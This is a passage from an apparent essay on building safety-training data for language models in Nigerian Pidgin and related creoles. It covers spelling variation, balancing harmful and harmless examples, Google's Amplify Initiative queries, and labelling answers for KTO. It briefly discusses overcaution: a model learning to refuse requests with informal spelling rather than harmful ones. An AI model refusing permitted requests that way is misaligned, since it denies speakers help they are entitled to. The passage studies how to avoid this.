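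Sister creoles usually have even less data than lexifiers, so they are most useful as a source of training examples when one has much more data than the others. Safety training in Tok Pisin, for example, could make a model safer in Bislama and Solomon Pijin, which share much of Tok Pisin's vocabulary and are also spelled largely by sound.

### What unstable spelling demands

A training set for Nigerian Pidgin has to cover more than one way of writing it. If five words in a request each have two common spellings, the request can be written in 32 ways. Nobody can collect them all, but several people can write requests in their own spelling, and software can add respellings like those that improved translation for Lin and colleagues. Web text alone won't balance the different ways of writing Pidgin because, according to figures cited by Adelani and colleagues, far more of it is in the BBC's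 form than in the form closer to everyday speech.

The harmless examples must vary as much as the harmful ones. If the harmful requests came from forums and the harmless ones from news sites, a model could learn to refuse requests with informal spelling instead of harmful requests. Lim and colleagues avoided this by taking both kinds from the same forums. A good test set would also include requests from writers whose spelling the model didn't see in training.

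The refusals don't need the same variety. A model has to read many spellings, but it can reply in one that most readers accept.

### Nigerian Pidgin prompts from local experts

Google's *Amplify Initiative* shows how such data could come from speakers. The project worked with Makerere University in Uganda and researchers in each country. They chose sensitive subjects such as health, law and finance, then recruited people who worked in those fields. Of the contributors to the final collection, 37 were Nigerian. The experts trained in workshops and on an Android app, then wrote queries, and the app warned them about near-duplicates. They labelled each query with its topic, the type of harm and any social group involved, and local reviewers checked the results.

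Only 336 of the 8,091 queries (about 4%) are in Nigerian Pidgin. They average 55 words, much longer than a typical test prompt, so they give a model more context and more Pidgin grammar to interpret.

The instructions asked for both formal and informal language, which should encourage variety. But reviewers also expected "very few grammar mistakes or misspellings", which is hard to judge in a language with no official spelling. A strict reviewer could reject the variation that a model needs in its training data. The contributors were professionals, many with advanced degrees, and may write closer to English than most speakers do. Many participants said they would be more comfortable speaking than writing. Recordings would capture more natural Pidgin, but transcribers would still have to choose spellings.

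The collection has queries but no replies, so it isn't yet a training set. It is also small compared with the 25,000 examples in the Singlish study or the 10,000 in Hausa. KTO could extend it with little effort, because it only needs each answer to be labeled good or bad. If five models answered each of the 336 queries and Pidgin speakers labeled every answer, that would produce 1,680 usable examples. Many of the queries should be answered with a correction, so the model would also learn when not to refuse.
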